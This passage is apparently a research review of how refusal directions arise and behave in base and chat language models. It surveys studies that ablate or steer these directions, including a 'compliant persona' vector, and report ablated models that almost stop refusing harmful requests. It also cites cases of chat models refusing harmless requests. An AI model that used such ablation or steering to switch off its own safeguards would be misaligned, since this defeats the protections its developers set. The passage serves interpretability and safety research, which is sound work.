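| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 96% |
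| Ministral 3 8B | 29.5% | 85.5% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that developers may now introduce safety behaviour during pretraining, by filtering the data or adding explicit safety examples. The Qwen3.5 result fits this suggestion, as does the fact that Qwen3.5 base models can write well-formed tool calls. Post-training barely raises this family's refusal rate on plainly harmful requests, so the rate can't be used to tell the base model from the chat model.

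Ministral 3 is newer than Llama 3.1 but refused less, so a later release date does not guarantee more refusals. Size does not explain the pattern either. *CircuitSteer* (2026) excluded the base version of Gemma 2 2B from its refusal tests because that model did not reliably refuse, yet the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B often refused. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) also found little refusal in an OLMo base model. These studies used different requests and prompts, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

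### A chat direction with weak roots in pretraining

Pretraining seems to contribute little to the refusal direction in the chat version of OLMo-3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions extracted separately from the base and chat models and found a cosine similarity of 0.155 (an angle of about 81 degrees). Unrelated directions with comparable statistics would rarely have a similarity above 0.07, so the base model contains a weak precursor of the chat model's direction.

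Directions computed from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, so noise in the estimates does not explain the low similarity between the base and chat models' directions. That similarity also did not grow late in pretraining. It stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints, while the base model's direction settled into its final form.

Fine-tuning can lower the similarity by rotating a model's representations without changing what they do. But the directions that represent moral content in OLMo-3 kept a similarity of about 0.76 with their base-model versions, and a rotation of that size cannot account for a similarity of 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built most of the refusal mechanism in this model.

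This result is compatible, even within one model, with the finding that base-model activations line up with the chat model's direction on harmful requests, although the two seem to conflict. For example, if a base model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests differ by 10 units, and that difference has a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the chat model's direction, the averages are 1.55 units apart along that direction. If individual requests vary along it by only about half a unit, the harmful and harmless ones will still form separate groups. A base model can therefore separate requests along the chat model's direction even if most of its own distinction between them lies in other directions.

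The angle between the directions also cannot show whether OLMo's chat direction would make its base model refuse. That depends on how the base model's later layers respond to the direction, which has to be tested with a steering experiment. Until someone runs one on OLMo-3, the evidence that pretraining supplies the chat model's refusal mechanism is strongest for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Ablated models that refuse less than their base models

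In some model families, an ablated chat model probably refuses much less often than its base model. In Arditi and colleagues' test, only 1% of the ablated Llama 3 8B model's replies contained a refusal phrase. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later model, refused 47.5% of requests in Peng and colleagues' test. If ablation restored the base model's behaviour, about half of the chat model's refusals should have remained. The gap is large, though the tests used different requests and a different prompt could change the base model's rate considerably.

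The evidence against full reversion is more direct for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, because the base model's own refusals depend on the direction that ablation removes. As before, W is a base-model matrix and P is the projection onto the refusal direction. The steering results imply that PW, the part of W that writes along this direction, is not zero and affects behaviour.

The closest pretrained counterpart of an ablated chat model is therefore a base model with the same direction removed. The difference between their matrices is

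(I − P)(W + D) − (I − P)W = (I − P)D

which is exactly what post-training changed outside the refusal direction. Adding an ablated base model to a comparison of base, chat and ablated models would help to separate the effects of those other changes from the effects of losing the direction.

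## Whether a base model's refusal direction works in the chat model

The experiments on Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA 1 mostly took a refusal direction from a chat model and applied it to the base model. The reverse test applies the base model's direction to the chat model. That direction should also control the chat model's refusals if post-training only strengthened a refusal mechanism that pretraining had built, but it should have little effect if post-training built most of the mechanism.

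In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues tested whether the base model's refusal direction works in the chat model for three pairs of models. It largely didn't work in two of the pairs, which seems to conflict with the evidence that base and chat models share a refusal direction.

### The transfer experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

Du and colleagues extracted a refusal direction for each model in the standard way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then ablated the direction on 100 harmful requests, added it on 100 harmless ones, and counted the replies that began with a phrase from a fixed list.

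The experiment also included Tulu 3 SFT, which other developers made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning. It isn't a stage in the training of the official Llama chat model, although Du and colleagues call it an intermediate model.

| Model tested | Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 21% | 1% |
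| Base | its own | 17% | 59% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | none | 99% | 1% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | its own | 79% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | base model's | 99% | 85% |
| Chat | none | 98% | 0% |
| Chat | its own | 1% | 100% |
| Chat | Tulu's | 36% | 98% |
| Chat | base model's | 95% | 8% |

Removing the chat model's own refusal direction almost eliminated its refusals, while removing the base model's direction left nearly all of them in place. Adding the base model's direction made the chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests.

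Tulu, by contrast, refused 85% of harmless requests when the base model's direction was added, more than the base model did with the same direction added. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model prone to refusing, and that the preference training in the official chat model reduced this tendency. The comparison can't show that preference training caused the difference, because the official model did not start from Tulu and the two were fine-tuned on different data.

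Tulu's direction removed more refusals from the official chat model than from Tulu itself. So two separate rounds of post-training produced directions that work similarly, although the base model's direction has a very low cosine similarity with both. The table fits two explanations. Both rounds may have amplified the same minor feature of the base model's activations, or similar training examples may have taught both models a similar new mechanism.

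The base model's refusal direction did not explain even the base model's own refusals, since removing it changed the number of refusals by four out of 100 requests. Adding it made the model refuse most harmless requests, though some of these replies may not be refusals in the usual sense. The phrase list used to count refusals includes "I don't" and "I am not", which could also begin a confused reply.

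### The contrast with truthfulness

Not all directions stop working after post-training. Du and colleagues also computed a truthfulness direction for each model, the difference between its average activations on true and false statements, and found that the base and chat models' directions were very similar. The unmodified chat model judged "The city of Paris is in China" to be false. Adding the base model's truthfulness direction made it answer "TRUE" with a probability of 94%, the same as when its own direction was added. On six sets of statements, the two directions' effects on the chat model differed by at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the largest possible change.

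Post-training therefore seems to have changed refusal much more than the judgement of simple facts. But the comparison was easier for truthfulness, because every Llama model was given the statements in the same layout and the experimenters took all the truthfulness directions from the same layer and token position. For refusal, the base and chat models had different prompt formats, and their directions came from different token positions.

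### Qwen and Gemma

Du and colleagues repeated the refusal test on the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which the earlier chat-to-base experiments had also used.

| | Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Gemma 2 9B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, no change | 85% | 98% |
| Own direction removed | 4% | 0% |
| Base model's direction removed | 13% | 87% |
| Harmless requests refused, no change | 3% | 2% |
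| Own direction added | 68% | 75% |
| Base model's direction added | 27% | 9% |

They conclude that the base model's direction did not successfully steer either chat model, which is fair for Gemma but understates the result for Qwen. Removing the base model's direction cut Qwen's refusals by 72 points, compared with 81 points for the chat model's own direction. Most of the Qwen chat model's refusals therefore depend on something that the base model's direction captures.

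Adding the base model's direction to Qwen had a weaker effect, possibly because of the vector's length. Ablation gives the same result whatever the vector's length, but addition moves the activations by that full length. If the base model's harmful and harmless averages are close together, the difference between them may point the right way but be too short to trigger a refusal. The experimenters who steered base models with chat directions could tune the strength of the addition, whereas Du and colleagues added the difference without scaling it.

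*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* also states in its introduction that refusal directions transfer from chat models to base models. None of its tables reports a test of this, and its discussion of related work credits the finding to the earlier experiments, which did not include Llama 3.1 8B. The conclusion that transfer is one-way therefore combines two separate studies, and its clearest example is Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen, ablating either model's direction worked in the other model. In LLaMA 1, removing the base model's direction did not stop the chat model, Vicuna, from refusing, but Vicuna's direction had also only partly worked in the base model.

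### Two different cosine measurements

Arditi and colleagues compared each base-model activation with the chat model's refusal direction, whereas Du and colleagues compared the two models' refusal directions. A base model's activations can separate harmful from harmless requests along the chat model's direction even when the two directions have a low similarity, as the OLMo-3 example showed.

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers and that the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0). In the base model, the harmful average minus the harmless average is (1, 5). The cosine similarity between the two directions is

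(1 × 1 + 5 × 0) / (√26 × 1) ≈ 0.2

so they are nearly at right angles, although the harmful average still lies one unit further along the chat direction than the harmless average does.

The two measurements do constrain each other. If all the base model's activations have the same length N, then

gap between the average cosines = cosine between the directions × (length of the base difference / N)

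If the cosine between the two directions is 0.2 and the base difference is half as long as a typical activation, harmful and harmless requests would differ by 0.1 on the first measurement. The difference between two averages cannot be longer than 2N, so at this cosine the gap could not exceed 0.4. A larger gap would mean that the cosine was above 0.2.

The same example can reproduce one-way transfer. Suppose both models decide whether to refuse from the first number alone, and post-training has changed the difference between the harmful and harmless averages from (1, 5) to (6, 0). In the base model, ablating either direction stops the refusals, because ablating the chat direction sets the first number to zero and ablating the base direction makes the two averages identical.

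Ablating the base direction in the chat model changes the difference between harmful and harmless requests only from (6, 0) to about (5.8, −1.2). The difference along the first axis keeps 96% of its size, so the model still refuses. Adding the base difference to the chat model moves a harmless request one unit along the first axis, but harmful requests lie six units away. Adding the chat difference to the base model moves a request six times as far along that axis as harmful content normally would.

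This is roughly the pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where both directions worked in the base model but only the chat model's own direction worked well in the chat model. The example shows that pretraining could supply the axis that controls refusal even if the base model's own direction points mostly elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that Gemma works this way. The cosine between two directions is symmetric, so a low value cannot by itself explain why transfer works one way and not the other.

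### Other reasons the directions might disagree

Token position is one possible cause. For Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues took the base model's direction at the fourth token from the end of the prompt and the chat model's at the last token. In the base model's plain layout, that fourth token probably falls at the end of the user's request, while the last token of the chat template comes right before the reply. The base direction may therefore reflect more of what the user asked, and the chat direction more of what the model is about to do.

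A difference in position does not necessarily indicate a different mechanism. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that the most effective position varied even among chat models from different families: it was the last token in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from the end in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from the end in Qwen3 8B.

Prompt format may also matter. Of the three pairs, only Qwen 1.5 0.5B used the same template, layer and token position for the base and chat models, and its base direction transferred best. Gemma's base and chat directions both came from the last token, but that token differed because the two templates ended differently. Three pairs are too few to separate the effect of format from that of model family. Qwen is also by far the smallest of the three, and its developers may have included instruction data in pretraining.

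A base model that seldom refuses presents another problem. Its harmful and harmless requests differ in content, but only occasionally in whether a refusal is about to follow. Let c be the part of the activations that reflects harmful content, and f the part that accompanies a coming refusal. Using the refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B, and assuming that the two parts simply add together, the directions would be about

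base: c + 0.20f

chat: c + 0.98f

The base direction then contains much less of the refusal component. But if c and f are at right angles and represent the same thing in both models, the cosine between the two directions can't fall below about 0.75, whatever the lengths of c and f. So a shortage of refusals alone would not explain the very low similarity in Llama. Either the token positions and formats changed the activations, or post-training changed how the model represents harm or refusal.

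Ablation is also less informative when a model rarely refuses. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, removing the base OLMo model's own direction had a negligible effect, but the model refused so rarely that the experiment could not have shown a large reduction in refusals even if that direction did control them.

Sampling error is a less likely explanation. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B from their base models and found that the refusal direction moved away from the base model's in every case. When they recomputed the directions with resampled prompts, the cosine similarity with the originals was mostly above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the fine-tuned Qwen3 models, where it was between 0.7 and 0.8. Directions this stable should not look unrelated just because of which requests the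 experimenters picked.

The choice of which requests to compare can still greatly change the refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed one kind of direction by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered, and another by comparing harmless requests that it refused with harmless ones that it answered. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds was only about 0.10. Two directions from the same training stage can therefore both reasonably be called "refusal directions" and be almost at right angles.

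### Supplying the refusals

Researchers can work with a base model that rarely refuses by writing the answers themselves. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as refusing, and the other did not. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and averaged the differences in its activations. Because only the answer changes, the resulting vector should contain little of the request's content.

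Vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B significantly steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. The similarity between base and chat vectors generally fell in later layers but had a peak between layers 7 and 15. These results are the best evidence that vectors can transfer from a base model to its chat version when both models read the same text and the experimenters supply the behaviour.

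The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence about refusal in conversation. In open-ended replies from the Llama 2 7B chat model, even the model's own refusal vector had almost no effect. GPT-4's average rating for refusal was 4.60 when Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the vector and 4.62 when they added it. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the corresponding ratings were 2.30 and 4.70. The vector that represents choosing a refusal from two options may differ from the one that makes a chat model decline a request in its own words.

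### Steering a model and finding what it uses

If adding a direction makes a model refuse, the model's later layers can turn that direction into a refusal. Harmful requests may still not normally produce enough of the direction to have this effect. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adding the model's own refusal direction could induce refusals, but the direction accounted for few of the refusals the model already gave.

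Conversely, a direction can respond to harmful requests but have little effect on refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested the two properties separately, using directions identified at different stages of a new training method. In the final Gemma 2 9B model, seven directions were significantly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but only four directions, when added individually, reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80%. For Llama 3 8B, the numbers were eight and five.

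Steering can also impose a whole role that a model would not adopt consistently by itself. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* trained a steering vector for each layer of Qwen3-4B-Base and left the model's weights unchanged. With these vectors, the model consistently acted as an assistant, called itself an AI and ended its turns. The base model's weights must already have been capable of producing this behaviour. But the vectors were trained to produce it, so their success is no evidence that the base model produces similar activations on ordinary prompts.

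Ablation comes closer to testing whether a model already uses a direction, provided that it leaves the model's other replies intact. The evidence that the model already uses the direction is therefore stronger for the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B than for LLaMA 1.

The failed transfer from base to chat suggests only that, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusals do not depend much on the direction given by the difference between the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The base model could still contain the chat model's refusal direction, and some of its own refusals could depend on it. One could test this in Llama 3.1 8B by ablating the chat model's direction in the base model and checking whether the base model's 21% refusal rate falls towards zero.

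## What the refusal direction represents

If the same refusal direction works in a base model and its chat version, the two models share whatever that direction represents. Arditi and colleagues left open what that is. It could be the recognition that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse, or a feature of the assistant character that the model plays.

| Reading | What the direction's presence in a base model would show | What ablation would leave |
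|---|---|---|
| Recognition of harm | Pretraining taught the model which requests are harmful | An assistant that complies because it no longer registers the harm |
| Decision to refuse | The base model already produces refusals through this direction | An assistant that registers the harm and complies anyway |
| Feature of the assistant character | Pretraining supplied part of the character that post-training made the default | A model with a weaker or different character |

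Finding harm recognition in a base model would reveal little about where refusal comes from, because a model needs it to predict text about crime well. If the direction determined whether a base model refused, the mechanism that people usually credit to chat training would exist before that training. If the direction represents the character the model plays, ablation would weaken that character, so this reading gives the most support to the reversion hypothesis.

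More than one reading can be true of the same direction, since it can mix harm, refusal and character.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so separating harm from refusal requires exceptions to this pattern. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that chat models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy.

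One study compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those it refused. At the end of the template, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. Leaving out the template's closing tokens cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2, so these tokens seem to contribute to the decision to refuse.

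Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, but adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the most effective layer in Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

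### Whether changing refusal changes the judgement of harm

To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Adding a direction that represents harm should change that answer to "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should leave it at "No", since "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal.

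As predicted, for harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the models' answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. This suggests that a model can stop refusing a request and still classify it as harmful.

However, subtracting the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly" on harmless requests, and the models are unlikely to have started classifying those as harmful. The direction probably favours "No" over "Certainly" whatever the question. If so, the "Certainly" answers on harmful requests could come from this bias, so they do not show that the judgement was preserved.

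The experimenters applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect when applied to the request alone. They also subtracted the refusal direction, which is a different edit from ablating it.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of these requests still clustered with those for other harmful requests. A model can therefore learn to comply without losing its representation of harm.

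Models do seem to comply with some harmful requests without representing them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues used the same activations to classify harmful requests that the unmodified models had accepted. This method classified 93.9% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2.

Other studies also find that harm and refusal are partly separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the signal separating harmful from harmless requests was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.10. But *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity varied with depth and the two directions separated only in certain layers. Where they overlap, ablating the refusal direction may also remove some information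 about harm.

It is also unclear whether recognising harm is enough to cause a refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even a very large increase in harm recognition did not raise refusals, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 94% refusal in Llama 3.

### Moral judgement after ablation

If harm recognition survives ablation, the ablated model is closer to an assistant that recognises harm and complies than to one that doesn't recognise harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested moral judgement, which is related to harm recognition, by giving three chat models 48 scenarios before and after ablation. The table combines these results with refusal rates on a separate set of harmful requests.

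| Chat model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral judgement before | Moral judgement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 73% or 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

The paper reports two scores for OLMo-3 after ablation, both close to its score before ablation. Qwen's score drops by three scenarios, which Reblitz-Richardson judges to be within the range that removing random directions produces. Removing refusal seems to leave moral judgement intact in these two models.

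Llama 3.1 is the clearest counterexample. Removing the refusal direction lowered its score by seven scenarios, or 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 25), while removing random directions of the same size left its score at about 74.7%. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, Llama's score fell by four scenarios, but it still refused 90% of harmful requests. Its judgement therefore worsened before its refusals changed, so learning to comply cannot have caused the damage.

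A classifier could still read moral content from Llama's activations with 100% accuracy after ablation, but the model used this information less well in its answers. An ablated model can thus fall between the two kinds of assistant without scruples, because it still represents harm but no longer fully uses that representation in its judgements.

Reblitz-Richardson traces the difference between the models to what their refusals depend on. He took pairs of matched requests that led to opposite judgements and copied activations from one request to the other. Copying only the part that represents moral content reproduced 85% of the full effect on refusal in Llama and 24% in OLMo-3. For moral judgement, the figures were 79% and 66%. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on broad moral content, and a direction computed from them would contain some of it. In OLMo-3, refusal depends mostly on a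 narrower signal of harm.

This explanation is based on small samples and a few models that differ in many other ways. The edit also removed only about half of Llama 3.1's refusals, whereas Arditi and colleagues almost eliminated refusals in Llama 3 8B. A better direction might damage moral judgement less.

### Eleven refusal directions

Chat models also decline requests that are not harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examined eleven sets of requests. Some asked for help with crimes or hate speech, some left out necessary information, some needed abilities the model lacks, and some treated the model as human, as in "Why did you hit me?" The researchers computed a separate direction for each set by comparing the model's activations on that set with its activations on harmless requests.

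In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions recomputed from new samples of the same set had an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between sets.

Adding any of the eleven directions at full strength nevertheless made Gemma refuse about equally often. It declined at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of harmless ones. The reason it gave depended on the direction. The researchers steered Gemma on 25 harmful requests per direction and had a language model classify the replies. With the direction from requests that treat the model as human, every refusal cited the model's nature or its inability to act. With the direction from incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear, and with the direction from crime requests, 88%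 cited safety or ethics. The reasons matched the directions less closely in Llama 3 8B, where the direction from requests that treat the model as human most often led to refusals citing safety or ethics (48%).

These results better fit the view that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse than the view that it represents harm. A model does not need to recognise harm to decline a question about why it hit the user, yet the direction derived from such questions made Gemma refuse almost everything. The direction seems to combine a general push towards refusal with information about the reason for refusing.

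The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. They ranked 16,384 features in each of three layers by how closely they tracked refusal in each set of requests. Almost 900 features were in the top thousand for all eleven sets. The researchers interpret these as a shared core of refusal and think other features determine its style. But some of the overlap may arise because ten of the eleven sets used the same harmless requests for comparison.

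Ablating the directions gave a different result from adding them. When ablated alone, ten of the eleven directions each eliminated less than 4% of Gemma's refusals, and the most effective eliminated 14%. Ablating directions computed from a mixture of all the sets eliminated 79% on average.

The choice of examples used to compute a refusal direction affects how well ablation works, even when the examples come from the same dataset. Ablating one direction removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating another, computed from a different selection of the same dataset, removed 75.8%. If a single ablation fails, the model may still have a refusal direction that the experimenters missed.

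A model that reasons before it answers may not have decided whether to refuse by the time it finishes reading the prompt. In GPT-OSS 20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the refusal direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals. When the model's reasoning began with an inserted argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. Inserting the opposite argument reversed five or six of ten refusals.

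In Gemma's chat model, a direction computed from harmful requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the one computed from incomplete requests. If the base model LLaMA 1 is similar, that would help explain why its claims of incapacity survived ablation.

### A persona that suppresses refusal

If the character reading is right, refusal should depend on the role the model is playing. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations under instructions to answer fully with activations under instructions to evade or refuse. They added this direction to the activations at layer 20 while the models processed and answered 313 harmful requests.

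| Change to the model | Llama: refusal rate | Qwen: refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
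| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Adding the persona direction almost eliminated Llama's refusals, but only 42% of its replies were harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off-topic. Both models stayed coherent on 50 harmless requests and refused none of them.

Zhong and Li propose that the model computes a refusal signal in earlier layers, and that the persona then controls in late layers whether this signal affects the reply. The word "refusal" in their title refers to the resulting visible behaviour, not to the earlier signal.

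The removal tests are the best evidence for this order. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 also restored Llama's refusals, to 96.8%, but this only undid the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative because the added direction had already passed through two layers. Refusals still returned, which suggests that most of the suppression happens later. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half of Llama's refusals.

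The failure of the refusal direction at layer 14 is harder to interpret. A safety classifier flagged 98% of Llama's replies in that condition as unsafe. But a judge rated their harmful detail at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3, lower than the 0.05 for the unmodified model, which refused nearly everything. Adding the refusal direction at such an early layer may have damaged the text, in which case the result is weak evidence of where the persona acts.

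The direction also may not represent a persona. Zhong and Li computed it from instructions to answer and instructions to refuse, so it could simply represent compliance. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding it also subtracts a little of the refusal direction. None of the experiments removed the direction from an otherwise unmodified model, so they show that an added persona can suppress refusal, but not that the normal assistant persona controls it.

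### Whether the assistant character survives ablation

If the persona only controls how a refusal signal affects the reply, ablating the signal should leave the persona in place. Zhong and Li's measurements support this. The cosine between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis was −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen, so removing the refusal direction would remove only about 1.4% of the axis's squared length in Llama and 0.4% in Qwen. A model could therefore lose its refusals and keep almost all of its assistant role by this measure.

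Chat training also seems to change the refusal direction more than the directions along which characters differ. *The Assistant Axis* found that the main character directions were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. In OLMo-3, the refusal directions of the base and chat models were only weakly similar. However, these results come from different model families, and the Gemma measurement used replies written by the chat model for both versions, which made a close match more likely.

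However, the order of layers protects the persona only while the model computes a single token. The compliant text an ablated model has already written is part of its input for the next token, so it can change the persona.

The Assistant character's harmlessness also involves more than refusing. *The Assistant Axis* prompted chat models to play harmful characters and then steered them towards the Assistant end of the axis. Harmful replies became much less common, but refusals rose only slightly, because the models mostly redirected the requests instead. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was playing an eco-extremist and suggested boycotts when asked about disrupting businesses.

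Only 15% of the ablated Llama 3 8B model's replies to harmful requests were safe in Arditi and colleagues' test. We might expect a higher share if ablated models still tended to redirect such requests. This is evidence against a fully intact character, but it isn't decisive, because steering may have pushed the models further towards the Assistant than they normally are.

The strongest evidence that ablation alters the assistant character comes from how models describe themselves. In Kim and colleagues' questionnaires, ablated models attributed far more of a mind to themselves than the chat models did. An assistant could change its opinion of itself and still act as an assistant, so this result suggests an altered assistant more than a return to the base model. Comparing the ablated, chat and base versions of a model on the Assistant Axis during ordinary conversations would show how much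 the role itself has changed.

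## Training experiments on where refusal comes from

Tests on finished models show how refusal differs before and after post-training, but they give only indirect evidence of how the difference arose. Researchers can get more direct evidence by testing a model at successive stages of training, or by changing the training and measuring the effect on refusal.

There are three main accounts of where refusal comes from. In the amplification account, a model learns to refuse during pretraining, and post-training makes it refuse more often. In the reuse account, pretraining produces components, such as features that respond to certain subjects, and post-training combines them into a new behaviour. In the construction account, post-training builds most of the mechanism.

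| | Amplification | Reuse | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the base model | Common, and dependent on the chat model's refusal direction | Rare | Rare |
| Features behind the chat model's refusals | Already respond to harmful requests in the base model | Exist in the base model but respond to other things | Largely new |
| Effect of a different training method | Stronger or weaker refusal along much the same direction | A different selection of old features | A different mechanism |

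A model could fit more than one account, because post-training might strengthen one part of a mechanism and build another.

### Refusal across the OLMo checkpoints

The developers of OLMo-2 1B published the base model and four later checkpoints: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO, one after a first round of reinforcement learning, and the finished chat model. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets gave each of the five models 60 harmful requests, computed a refusal direction at every layer, and measured how many refusals ablation removed.

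The base model seldom refused, so ablation had little to remove. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every request. Ablation already removed refusals after supervised fine-tuning, but it removed many more from the three checkpoints that followed. The refusal directions from all four checkpoints were closely aligned, so the direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to have set the refusal direction, and refusal seems to have depended more on that direction after DPO.

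At least in the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injected concepts emerged only with DPO, later in training than refusal. If the two abilities develop at different stages, it is less surprising that ablation can remove refusal and leave the detection circuit working.

These results count against amplification in OLMo-2 1B, though not decisively. Labunets notes that the base model may contain refusal mechanisms that this method of computing a direction cannot find. The checkpoints also differ in training data and duration, so the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training produced the direction.

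Reblitz-Richardson tracked the directions that represent moral content and refusal through the training of OLMo-3 7B. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with their fully trained form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not rotate them further. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model.

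The chat model's refusal direction is also among those along which its activations vary least. In the base model, by contrast, about 37% of dimensions vary less than the precursor to this direction. Post-training apparently placed refusal in a part of the activation space that the model otherwise uses little, which may be why ablation did so little damage to moral judgement in OLMo-3.

### Repeated openings and a single direction

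Labunets proposes that a single direction can control refusal because example refusals nearly all begin the same way. In supervised fine-tuning, learning the first token of an example refusal pulls the final-layer activation in the direction

w(r) − Σ p(k) w(k)

Here w(k) is the vector the model uses to score token k, p(k) is the probability it currently gives that token, and r is the desired first token. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", w(r) is the same in every example, so training on requests about hacking, poison and fraud pushes the activations in a similar direction. If the refusals open in different ways, w(r) varies and the directions are more spread out.

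Stable rank measures the effective number of directions in a set of vectors. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it equals one divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common one. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 16 if the refusals divide evenly among 16 tokens. If half of the refusals begin with "I", it is 2, however varied the rest are.

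Labunets tested whether refusal training moves activations along the refusal direction by training the finished chat model one very small step at a time. Each step made the model more likely to begin a refusal, a compliant reply or a string of random English words. Steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and the other steps moved them the opposite way. The movements had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, even though each set contained 60 requests.

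This fits the proposed mechanism but is weak evidence about how the direction originally formed. The finished model already used the direction to refuse, so a step that made refusal more likely would probably have moved activations along it however the direction had formed.

In a second experiment, Labunets fine-tuned the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using a set of refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in each run. Each run stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, to make the models comparable. With more first tokens, the activations behind refusal spread over more directions, and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. When Labunets followed two of the runs through training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and 37.5 with 16.

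These chemistry questions were harmless, so fine-tuning can make a model refuse along a direction that ablation can remove even when there is no harm to recognise. This favours construction over amplification. However, the fine-tuning started from a chat model that already refused harmful requests, so it may only have connected the chemistry questions to the existing mechanism. Starting from the base model would have been a better test.

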